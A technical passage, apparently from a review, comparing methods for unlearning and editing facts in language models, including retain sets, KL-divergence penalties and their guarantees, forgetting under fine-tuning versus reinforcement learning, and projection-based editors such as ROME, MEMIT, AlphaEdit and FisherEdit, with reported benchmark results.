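Forgetting came close to the level of a retrained model in all three. MMLU scores did not fall, but the model lost 22% to 30% of its score on retained material from the same source as the deleted text. One would expect this result from the method, because the ordinary words in a forget example can help preserve grammar and common phrases but contain few of the neighboring facts that a developer would want to protect.

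The same split appears on TOFU, where SHRED raised the overall usefulness score from 0.63 to 0.66 but lowered the average probability of a correct answer about retained authors from 0.99 to 0.74. Two methods that trained on retained data kept that probability at 0.99 and 0.89. SHRED's overall score rose because the model became better at questions about real authors (0.07 to 0.25) and world facts (0.02 to 0.11). Fine-tuning on fictional authors had suppressed that knowledge, and unlearning some of them restored part of it. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so gains on the weakest measures can outweigh a large loss on a strong one.

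Hu and colleagues conclude that SHRED offers the best available balance on all their benchmarks, ahead of methods with a retain set. It does beat most of them. On the books, NPO with retained data forgot slightly less and scored 0.45 on the material to keep, compared with SHRED's 0.52. But in the main results on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, CEU with retained data did better than SHRED. It left 26.5% of the material it was meant to forget, compared with 27.7% for SHRED, and scored 58.2 on general tests, compared with 56.5. A method with a retain set may also do poorly because of how it uses the data, so the comparison doesn't show that the data was useless.

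SHRED is better suited to deleting specific documents than to removing a hazardous subject. Hu and colleagues note that WMDP's questions cover concepts that never appear in its forget texts, and SHRED can't mark tokens that aren't in those texts.

### What quantity, coverage and selection contribute

Beyond a modest amount of ordinary text, quantity is the least important factor. A few dozen passages, or about 1% replay in ordinary fine-tuning, can protect most of a model's general ability, though longer edits need more distinct text to avoid memorization. Adding more general text does little to protect neighbors of the edited content, because so little of it concerns them.

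What the retained data covers determines which knowledge survives, at least with the common methods. Selecting examples carefully makes a limited number of them more effective, but the gains vary by method. Matching question structure gains about 7 to 15 points, while pruning the forget set gains under 0.05 on neighboring questions. A sensible retain set would therefore combine a small general sample with many close neighbors that ask for the same types of fact as the forget set. The developer should keep some of those neighbors out of the retain set for testing, since a model can recover on its retained examples and still fail on similar questions.

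Even with well-chosen data, neighboring knowledge in Xu and colleagues' experiments remained 16 to 20 points below its original level. No one has published a formula like Bethune and colleagues' for predicting how many neighbors the retained data must include to close that gap.

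## Limiting how far the model's outputs may move

After choosing good retained examples, a developer must decide what the edited model has to do on them. The developer can require only that it keep giving the correct answers, or that all its next-token probabilities stay close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The second requirement provably limits how far an ability can decline, but the limit is loose for long answers and covers only the kinds of prompt on which the developer measures the KL divergence.

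### How the penalty works

The developer runs both models on the same retained text, averages the KL divergence between their predictions over all positions, multiplies the average by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the edit loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain set}}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

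Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the edited model and $T$ is the number of tokens. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) combines this penalty with gradient ascent, sets $\lambda$ to 1 and pairs each forget example with a random retained one. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) sums the penalty over token positions instead of averaging it, so the same $\lambda$ gives a much stronger penalty on long texts.

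The penalty discourages changes in the model's outputs but doesn't cap them. Before the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. For small edits, the penalty then grows with the square of the weight change. The retained predictions drift until the penalty's gradient cancels the gradient of the edit loss. A developer who wants a cap has to measure the KL divergence during the edit, and stop or raise $\lambda$ when it gets too high.

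The order of the two models in the formula also matters. With the original first, as above, the penalty is large when the edited model gives very little probability to an answer that the original gave a high probability. Suppose the original splits its probability evenly between two good answers and the edited model splits it 99 to 1. The KL divergence is 1.61 with the original first and 0.64 with the edited model first. Now suppose the original gives almost all its probability to "Paris", and the edited model gives 10% to a name that the original gave one chance in 100,000. The divergence is then 0.11 with the original first and 0.83 with the edited model first. *CALIBURN* (2026) puts the edited model first, which seems better suited to penalizing a newly inserted name that appears in the wrong places.

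Whichever order the developer picks, what the penalty protects depends largely on the prompts. Including harmless virology questions preserves the model's answers about virology, and including harmful requests that the model refuses preserves its safety behavior. The penalty preserves whatever the original model did on these prompts, good or bad. If a retained passage contains the hazardous knowledge, the penalty works against the edit. If the developer has corrected who someone's mother is and a retained question is about that person's siblings, the penalty blocks a ripple effect the developer wants, which is for the siblings to change too.

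### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Suppose a grader gives every answer a score $s(y)$ between 0 and 1. For one prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives the answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the edited model does. The expected score drops by $\sum_y (P(y)-Q(y))\,s(y)$. The worst case is that every answer that became less likely scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. The drop then equals the total probability that moved from the first group to the second, which is called the total variation distance. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance:

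$$\text{drop}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 per answer therefore allows a drop of at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.10$, such as a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%.

This figure applies to a whole answer, whose divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. At 0.001 per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 0.2, which allows a drop of up to about 0.32. The table gives the largest possible drop for other cases.

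| KL divergence per token | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 (no limit) |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1 (no limit) | no limit |

Because the limit on the drop scales with the square root of the divergence, halving that limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. To guarantee a drop of at most one point on 200-token answers, the developer would have to keep the divergence at or below one millionth per token.

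Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model much further than that. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues trained models with 3 to 32 billion weights to behave safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems using a range of settings. Most runs stayed within a divergence of 0.3 per token. At that level, the guarantee provides no protection for any answer longer than six tokens. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3.

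The guarantee is tighter where the original model is reliable. Sabbaghi and colleagues approximate the worst drop as $\sqrt{2\cdot\mathrm{KL}\cdot\mathrm{Var}(s)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the original model's scores. This matches the limit above when the original model is 50% accurate, but at 95% accuracy a divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of only about 4 points, compared with 10 under the earlier limit.

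### The prompts must come from the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, extend the guarantee from one prompt to a whole task. If the scores span a range $B$ and answers have at most $H$ tokens, then

$$|\text{old score}-\text{new score}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token. The proof uses the same steps as above and then averages over prompts.

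The average has to be over prompts from the task the developer wants to protect, and over answers the old model wrote. A penalty computed on Wikipedia passages or human-written solutions limits changes to the model's predictions after human-written text. It gives no guarantee about answers the model writes itself, because one unusual token early in an answer can lead to text unlike any passage the penalty was computed on.

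A low average divergence over prompts can also hide severe damage to one topic, just as a low average loss can. If the divergence is 2 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is 0.02, which guarantees that accuracy over the whole set falls by at most 10 percentage points. But accuracy on the affected prompts could fall from 100% to about 14%. A developer who wants a guarantee for virology has to measure the divergence on virology prompts alone.

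### Using the new task to predict forgetting

A general-purpose model has too many old tasks to list, so in *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proposed measuring the KL divergence on the new task, where the prompts are available. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The training text in reinforcement learning is therefore on-policy data, meaning that it comes from the model being trained.

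Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, in separate runs, and training a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used only a right-or-wrong score and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

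To find out why, they ran a much smaller test, training a three-layer network to classify digits and pictures of clothing, then training it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could get a perfect score in many ways. Across about 500 runs per method, the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

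Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the difference between the two methods but found a weaker link with KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, on MMLU or on an arithmetic puzzle. The drop is the average loss of accuracy, in points, on tasks they did not train on, and a negative drop is an improvement. These tasks included mathematics and two safety tests.

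| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

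In experiments with two smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop was only 0.52. This corresponds to about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% in *RL's Razor*, although the earlier figure comes from fitting a more flexible curve.

Part of the gap comes from pooling tasks with very different scales. After supervised fine-tuning, the divergence was around 800 to 1,250 on the arithmetic puzzle and 3 to 61 on the other two tasks. When calculated for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the others, with only six models per task. But most of this correlation reflects the contrast between models trained with reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and all the other models. Chen and colleagues also ran two versions of supervised fine-tuning, one on a larger model's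 answers and one on the original model's own correct answers. The version with the greater divergence forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between them.

A developer can therefore use KL divergence on the new task to detect that an edit has moved the model a long way, but not to rank similar edits reliably. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead measures KL divergence on the tasks to be retained, as the guarantee requires.

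### Reinforcement learning also forgets

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, because the models had probably seen similar tasks in their original training. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, on five recent tasks in a row: medical images, finding a path through a maze, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, has an optional KL penalty that uses prompts from the current task.

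| Model | Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Supervised | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| 2B | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2B | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 4B | Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4B | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| 8B | Supervised | 62.6% | 42.6% | 20.0 |
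| 8B | GRPO | 66.1% | 56.6% | 9.5 |

Reinforcement learning roughly halved the average forgetting, but some losses were much larger than the average. The 2B model solved 54.8% of the mazes after learning them with GRPO, but only 17.1% after training on the three later tasks.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. In their results, however, accuracy on old tasks fell about 40% less with the penalty in both the 2B and 4B models. In the 2B model this is partly because it had learned less to begin with, but the 4B model learned almost as much as without the penalty, and its final accuracy was nearly 4 points higher. The penalty probably gives old tasks some protection by limiting the model's overall movement, but it doesn't guarantee that they are preserved. Their alternative, CPO, needs no old prompts.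 It penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it raised the 4B model's final accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the reinforcement learning method it builds on.

Training on even one new task can seriously damage a model's performance on others. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained the same family of models on a single task and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. One score fell by up to 67% of its original value, but the average stayed flat because other scores rose. Each existing method they tried, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lowered the score on at least one benchmark by 36% or more.

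Kumar and colleagues' remedy complicates the rule that the prompts decide what a penalty protects. It holds the model's predictions in place on sequences of random tokens. It compares the average meaning of the predicted tokens instead of using KL divergence, so a switch between synonyms counts for little. This kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1%, and with enough random sequences it worked at least as well as with a curated set of real examples, plausibly because general drift shows up on almost any input. But they also prove, under their assumptions, that random text can't prevent interference with abilities close to the new task. Protecting those abilities, which a targeted edit puts most at risk, requires real content.

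### Why on-policy data keeps changes small

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question with "four" 30% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and something wrong the other 50%. If both correct forms are rewarded, the closest model that always answers correctly keeps their three-to-two ratio, giving "four" 60% of the time and "4" 40%. Its KL divergence from the original, with the new model first, is 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use "4" moves all the probability to that form, and the divergence is 1.61, more than twice as large for the same accuracy.

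Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest perfect solution under certain conditions. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

Several experiments suggest that how much a model forgets depends on the training text itself. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used on-policy data and two did not, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods forgot less, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found about the same amount of forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

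Reinforcement learning isn't essential, however. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels nearest to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues got most of the benefit by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuning it on the correct ones, but answers collected only once, before training, were not enough.

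*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows the difference in a simplified model that mixes an old behavior with a new one. Training on new examples alone until they are fully fitted reduces the old behavior's share to zero, and mixing in a share $\lambda$ of old examples keeps it only at $\lambda$. On-policy training toward a mixture that includes the old behavior preserves it without replay. Actual language models retain far more of the old behavior with 1% replay than the simplified model predicts, probably because the prompt usually indicates which behavior fits.

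### When the purpose is to move the outputs

An edit has to change some answers, and the same theory gives the minimum size of that change. If the original model produces an acceptable answer to a prompt with probability $a$, making it do so every time requires a KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited} \,\|\, \text{original})$ of at least $-\log a$ on that prompt. This minimum is 0.7 nats if the original model gives an acceptable answer half the time, 4.6 if it does so once in a hundred times, and 13.8 if it does so once in a million. On-policy training can avoid unnecessary movement but can't go below this minimum.

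Reinforcement learning therefore suits some edits much better than others. A model that already refuses 30% of requests for bomb-making instructions produces plenty of refusals to reward. A model that has never heard of the Scottish National Party's new treasurer, McDonald, may give the correct name once in a million attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt. The correct name would almost never appear in a sample that small, so there would usually be no correct answer to reward. Chen and colleagues found in a simulation that reinforcement learning also begins to cause forgetting when the target is far from the model's existing behavior. For unlearning, the model can usually produce a refusal, but the reinforcement learning runs by Xu and colleagues still left neighboring knowledge well below its original level.

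In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal avoid the problem for new facts by letting the model read the fact first. They split a document into sentences and record the original model's predictions for a sentence when it can see the preceding ones. They then train a copy to make the same predictions without seeing them, using KL divergence as the main loss. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning on one set of documents lowered scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and over 25 in mathematics. Their method lowered each by less than 5 points and taught the model more of the new material. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, or having the model rephrase the documents, left roughly as much damage as fine-tuning alone.

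A developer should therefore limit KL divergence only on neighboring prompts whose answers should stay the same, not on the edited prompts or those whose answers ought to follow from the edit. The original model is still available, so the developer can use it to generate the answers that the guarantee requires, and can check each topic separately. The guarantee is much more useful for short answers. A one-token reply to a multiple-choice question can diverge by 0.02 and lose at most 10 points, while for a 200-token explanation the same 0.02 has to cover all the tokens.

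## Restricting which weight directions an edit may use

A KL penalty takes effect only once the edit has begun to change the model's outputs. A developer can also work out in advance which weight changes would disturb protected knowledge, then penalize or forbid them. Several of these methods have proofs, but the proofs cover only one layer or one small step. In practice, much of the protection comes from keeping the weight changes small.

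### Two ideas from continual learning

In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Training on a new task minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$. A common estimate is the squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over examples of the old task. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that half the weighted sum approximates the KL divergence that a small weight change causes on those examples. The developer computes the importances once and then no longer needs the old data.

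The approximation ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with importance 1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 causes actual damage of 0.02. The formula estimates the damage as 0.01 in both cases.

Gradient projection takes the other route and removes the harmful part of an update. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced it to continual learning, also in 2017. With one old task, the rule is

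$$\tilde g = g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}\quad\text{if } g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}<0,$$

and otherwise the gradient stays as it is. Suppose the new task's gradient is (−1, 2) and the old task's is (2, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so the planned step would increase the first weight and raise the old loss. The rule changes the gradient to (0, 2), which leaves the first weight alone. With several old tasks, the method looks for the closest gradient that conflicts with none of them.

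### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a layer

ROME and MEMIT rely on a more specific account of where a model stores facts. Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward network with an output matrix $W$. At each token, the network's inner activations form a vector $k$, called the key, which $W$ maps to an output $v=Wk$, called the value. At the last token of a subject's name, the key encodes the subject and which fact about it is needed, and the value encodes that fact.

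To edit a fact, ROME first chooses a layer that strongly affects the model's recall of facts. It then searches for a value $v_1$ that would make the model give the new answer, and changes $W$ so that the fact's key $k_1$ produces it. In simplified form, the change is

$$\Delta=\frac{(v_1-Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

The edit also changes the output for any other key $k$ that overlaps with $k_1$. If both keys have length 1 and their inner product is 0.8, the output for $k$ moves 80% as far as the output for $k_1$. The full version of ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce this side effect.

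MEMIT edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. It places the new keys and values in matrices $K_1$ and $V_1$, collects keys to preserve in $K_0$, and minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2.$$

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the change in the outputs for the preserved keys. The solution has a closed form, so no training loop is needed once the target values are known:

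$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)K_1^\top\big(\lambda K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

The preserved keys usually come from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. As with gradient difference, a fixed weight $\lambda$ balances the edit term against the preservation term, and neither term has a hard limit.

### AlphaEdit's projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a constraint called null-space projection. They restrict the update to directions that, in theory, don't affect the preserved keys at all:

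1. Collect the preserved keys $K_0$ and compute the square matrix $K_0K_0^\top$. Its eigenvectors are the directions the keys use, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly they use that direction.
2. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero and build from them a projector $P$ with $PK_0=0$.
3. Apply the update $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$. The layer's outputs for the preserved keys then stay the same, because $(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$.

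With the preserved keys taken care of, the method drops MEMIT's penalty on them and minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2.$$

The second term protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, which matters in sequential editing, where a developer edits the same model many times. The third term keeps the update small. The projector doesn't depend on the new facts, so the developer can compute it once and reuse it.

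The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact. The neighboring questions ask for the same kind of fact about related subjects.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

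These scores are based only on which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. By that standard, ROME and MEMIT had erased nearly all of the model's knowledge of neighboring facts. AlphaEdit did much better but still lost over 21 points on them. AlphaEdit did worse in the earlier KLOD experiments, which used a stricter test based on the model's single most likely token.

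### A projection in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the developer preserves a single key, (1, 0). The projector then sets the first component of any update to zero. The edit must raise the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1. Without projection, the smallest update that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8). With projection, it is (0, 1.25), because only the second weight can change.

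| Key | Change without projection | Change with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preserved fact (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Similar fact (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Fact outside the preserved set (0, 1) | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The preserved fact does not change. The similar fact shares most of its first component with the preserved one, but its second component is unprotected, so it still moves three-quarters as far as the edited fact. The last fact moves farther than it would have without any protection, because the projected update is larger.

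The update grows further as the edited key approaches a preserved one. For an edited key of (0.995, 0.1), the projected update must be ten times as large as the ordinary one. This is a serious problem for facts about the same subject, such as a person's mother and birthplace, which can have very similar keys because the editor reads both keys at the person's name.

Preserving the similar fact as well would rule out every edit, since the two preserved keys together use both directions. Real layers have the same problem. The matrix these methods edit in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 input directions, and 100,000 varied keys can easily use all of them to some extent.

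### Leakage over thousands of edits

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so any nonzero update changes the output for at least one preserved key. To allow edits anyway, AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a small threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.02, as zero. The preserved keys still have small components in the corresponding directions, so each edit changes their outputs slightly.

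This leakage is measured as $\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|$, where $V_0$ holds the original outputs. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. A plausible reason is that MEMIT still penalizes changes to the preserved outputs, while AlphaEdit removed that penalty on the assumption that the projection made it unnecessary.

A bound on the leakage comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who use the same kind of projection for unlearning in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. If the projector keeps only directions with eigenvalues below $\gamma$, then

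$$\|\Delta P K_0\|\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta P\|.$$

With a threshold of 0.01, the leakage is at most a tenth the size of the update. This bound is useful only while the total update stays small, and thousands of edits can add up to a large update.

Liu and colleagues prove that penalizing changes to previously edited keys shrinks the total weight change, provided that the individual updates never point in opposing directions. This would explain why the penalty preserves general ability as well as the earlier edits. Two other ways of shrinking the updates, a stronger penalty on the preserved keys and a penalty on randomly chosen keys, made the edits less successful.

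BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty, adds the keys of past edits to the set that defines the projector, and recomputes the projector about every 1,000 edits. In its developers' tests, BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits, while most of the other editors had ruined the model by then and almost none of their edits worked.

### An independent test of AlphaEdit

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the original experiments with the published code. At 2,000 edits, their scores for edited, rephrased and neighboring questions closely matched the original scores. They then continued to 10,000 edits. Each table cell gives the score on edited questions, then on neighboring questions.

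| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3%, 69.0% | 49.0%, 49.5% | 69.4%, 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5%, 66.5% | 48.2%, 46.7% | 47.5%, 44.9% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5%, 66.1% | 49.2%, 51.3% | 48.5%, 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8%, 75.7% | 48.3%, 51.4% | 97.8%, 62.2% |

The scores at 5,000 edits look suspicious. All four models scored 48% to 49% on the edited questions, and GPT-J then recovered almost completely, which is hard to reconcile with accumulating damage. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact of the evaluation.

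Other tests give better evidence that Llama 3 8B deteriorated. Its MMLU score fell steadily from about 0.6 after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits to near 0.1 after 10,000. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. The model's score on it also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, which shows that factual corrections can damage safety behavior too.

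The method also doesn't work on every model. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B scored 99.8% on the edited questions and lost only 4 points on neighboring ones, but Gemma 2 2B scored 45.3% on the edited questions. This is probably because Gemma rescales the feed-forward network's output before passing it on, while the method relies on changes to that output carrying through unaltered. Phi-3 also failed, but it scored close to 50% even before editing, so its results reflect the test more than AlphaEdit.

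The edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their scores matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a bug in the code caused this. A test that compares the probabilities of two answers would miss either problem.

### Is the projection doing the work?

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of AlphaEdit's projection from that of its penalty on update size. They found that the projector is almost the identity matrix, which leaves an update unchanged. Only a few dozen directions in the layer they examined had eigenvalues above the threshold, so the projector removed those and left thousands available. This is consistent with the leakage in BetaEdit, because the preserved keys still use the remaining directions to some extent.

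They then turned the projector off and applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. For most settings of the size penalty, the results were nearly the same with and without projection. Weakening the penalty to 0.00001 had a much larger effect than removing the projector. The updates grew by many orders of magnitude, and the edits failed. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold to strengthen the projection protected neighboring facts better, but far fewer edits succeeded.

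FisherEdit, the paper's own method, drops the projector and adapts elastic weight consolidation to this kind of editing. It replaces the plain size penalty with $\lambda\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$, which penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. The scores below come from single runs on Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Size penalty | Edited questions | Neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
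| AlphaEdit, default | 1 | 99.8% | 73.3% |
| AlphaEdit, weaker penalty | 0.001 | 99.9% | 75.0% |
| Plain size penalty, no projector | 0.001 | 99.9% | 72.2% |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.9% | 75.7% |

A plain size penalty scores within about a point of AlphaEdit's default version, which supports the main finding. But at equal penalty strength, the version with the projector scores almost 3 points higher on neighboring questions, so the projection may contribute a little.

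FisherEdit's advantage on these questions is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random orderings of the edits, FisherEdit averaged 73.9% and AlphaEdit 73.8%. FisherEdit did improve accuracy on rephrased questions, from 90.2% to 92.7%.

The gap is larger on RippleEdits, whose preservation questions include other facts about the edited subject. After 1,000 edits to Olmo 3 7B, AlphaEdit scored 33.4% on preserved facts and FisherEdit scored 42.3%, so both methods left the model preferring the newly inserted answer to the correct one on most of these questions. On Mistral 7B, the scores were 45.7% and 51.1%. Neither a projection nor an importance penalty estimated from general data reliably protects the facts most closely related to an edited one.

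### Correcting each unlearning step

ROME, MEMIT and their successors use a formula to compute a change to a layer. But unlearning usually takes many training steps, so a developer can apply gradient projection at each step. GRU, the gradient correction by Wang and colleagues described earlier, uses the continual-learning rule with the unlearning gradient as $g_{\text{new}}$ and the retained gradient as $g_{\text{old}}$.

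A gradient from one small batch of retained examples is noisy, so GRU uses a running average. At each step, it multiplies the old average by $1-\gamma$ and adds $\gamma$ times the new gradient. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the average mostly reflects the last ten or so batches. GRU also caps the length of each step, because the guarantee assumes small steps.

Wang and colleagues added GRU to five unlearning methods on TOFU and improved both forgetting and general usefulness. For example, when they used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, adding GRU raised the log p-value for matching a retrained model from −16.9 to −3.5, where 0 is a perfect match.

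GRU protects only the average loss on the retained text, so it can fail to prevent damage to a topic that makes up little of that text. A developer could instead compute a gradient for each protected topic and require that the step not conflict with any of them, as the original continual-learning method does for old tasks. This requires enough text on each topic to estimate its gradient.

A variant called TRU needs no retained data. It computes a separate weight change for forgetting each example and uses the other forget examples as the protected set. When 10% of TOFU's authors were removed from Llama-2-7B, the model's usefulness score fell from 0.63 to 0.47 with TRU and to 0.29 with NPO. Like SHRED, TRU cannot directly protect knowledge that is absent from the forget set.

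### A bound that depends on curvature

Even a step at right angles to the retained gradient can raise the retained loss through curvature, the second term in the expansion introduced earlier. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, bound this effect for one part of their method, ROSU. Each training step has four parts:

1. Remove from the forget gradient its component along the retained gradient.
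2. Move the weights temporarily a distance $\rho$ in the remaining direction, to a trial point where the forget loss is higher.
3. Compute the retained gradient at the trial point, and use it to adjust the original weights so that the retained loss stays low even there.
4. Take a separate forgetting step in the direction found in part 1.

The bound on the retained loss $L_r$ at the trial point is

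$$|L_r(\text{trial})-L_r(\text{current})|\le\tfrac12M_r\rho^2,$$

where $M_r$ is the largest curvature of the retained loss between the two points. The bound says little about the finished model. It covers one temporary move, while the damage from hundreds of actual steps can accumulate. In the main TOFU experiment, $\rho$ was 0.4, so the bound keeps the rise below 0.05 only if the largest curvature is under about 0.6. Neural networks often have much steeper directions.

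The constraint also slows forgetting, especially where the knowledge to be forgotten is most entangled with the knowledge to be retained. If the cosine between the forget and retained gradients is $c$, the permitted direction raises the forget loss only $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as fast as the unrestricted one. Forgetting proceeds at 60% of the unrestricted rate when the cosine is 0.8, but at only 14% when it is 0.99, the level found in one of the image classifiers discussed earlier.

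An ablation shows that projection alone isn't enough. When Cai and colleagues kept the forgetting step but removed the repair, the model forgot the target but also lost knowledge it was meant to keep in every setting, even though each step was orthogonal to the gradient for that knowledge. With only the repair, the model preserved this knowledge but forgot too little of the target in all the image experiments.

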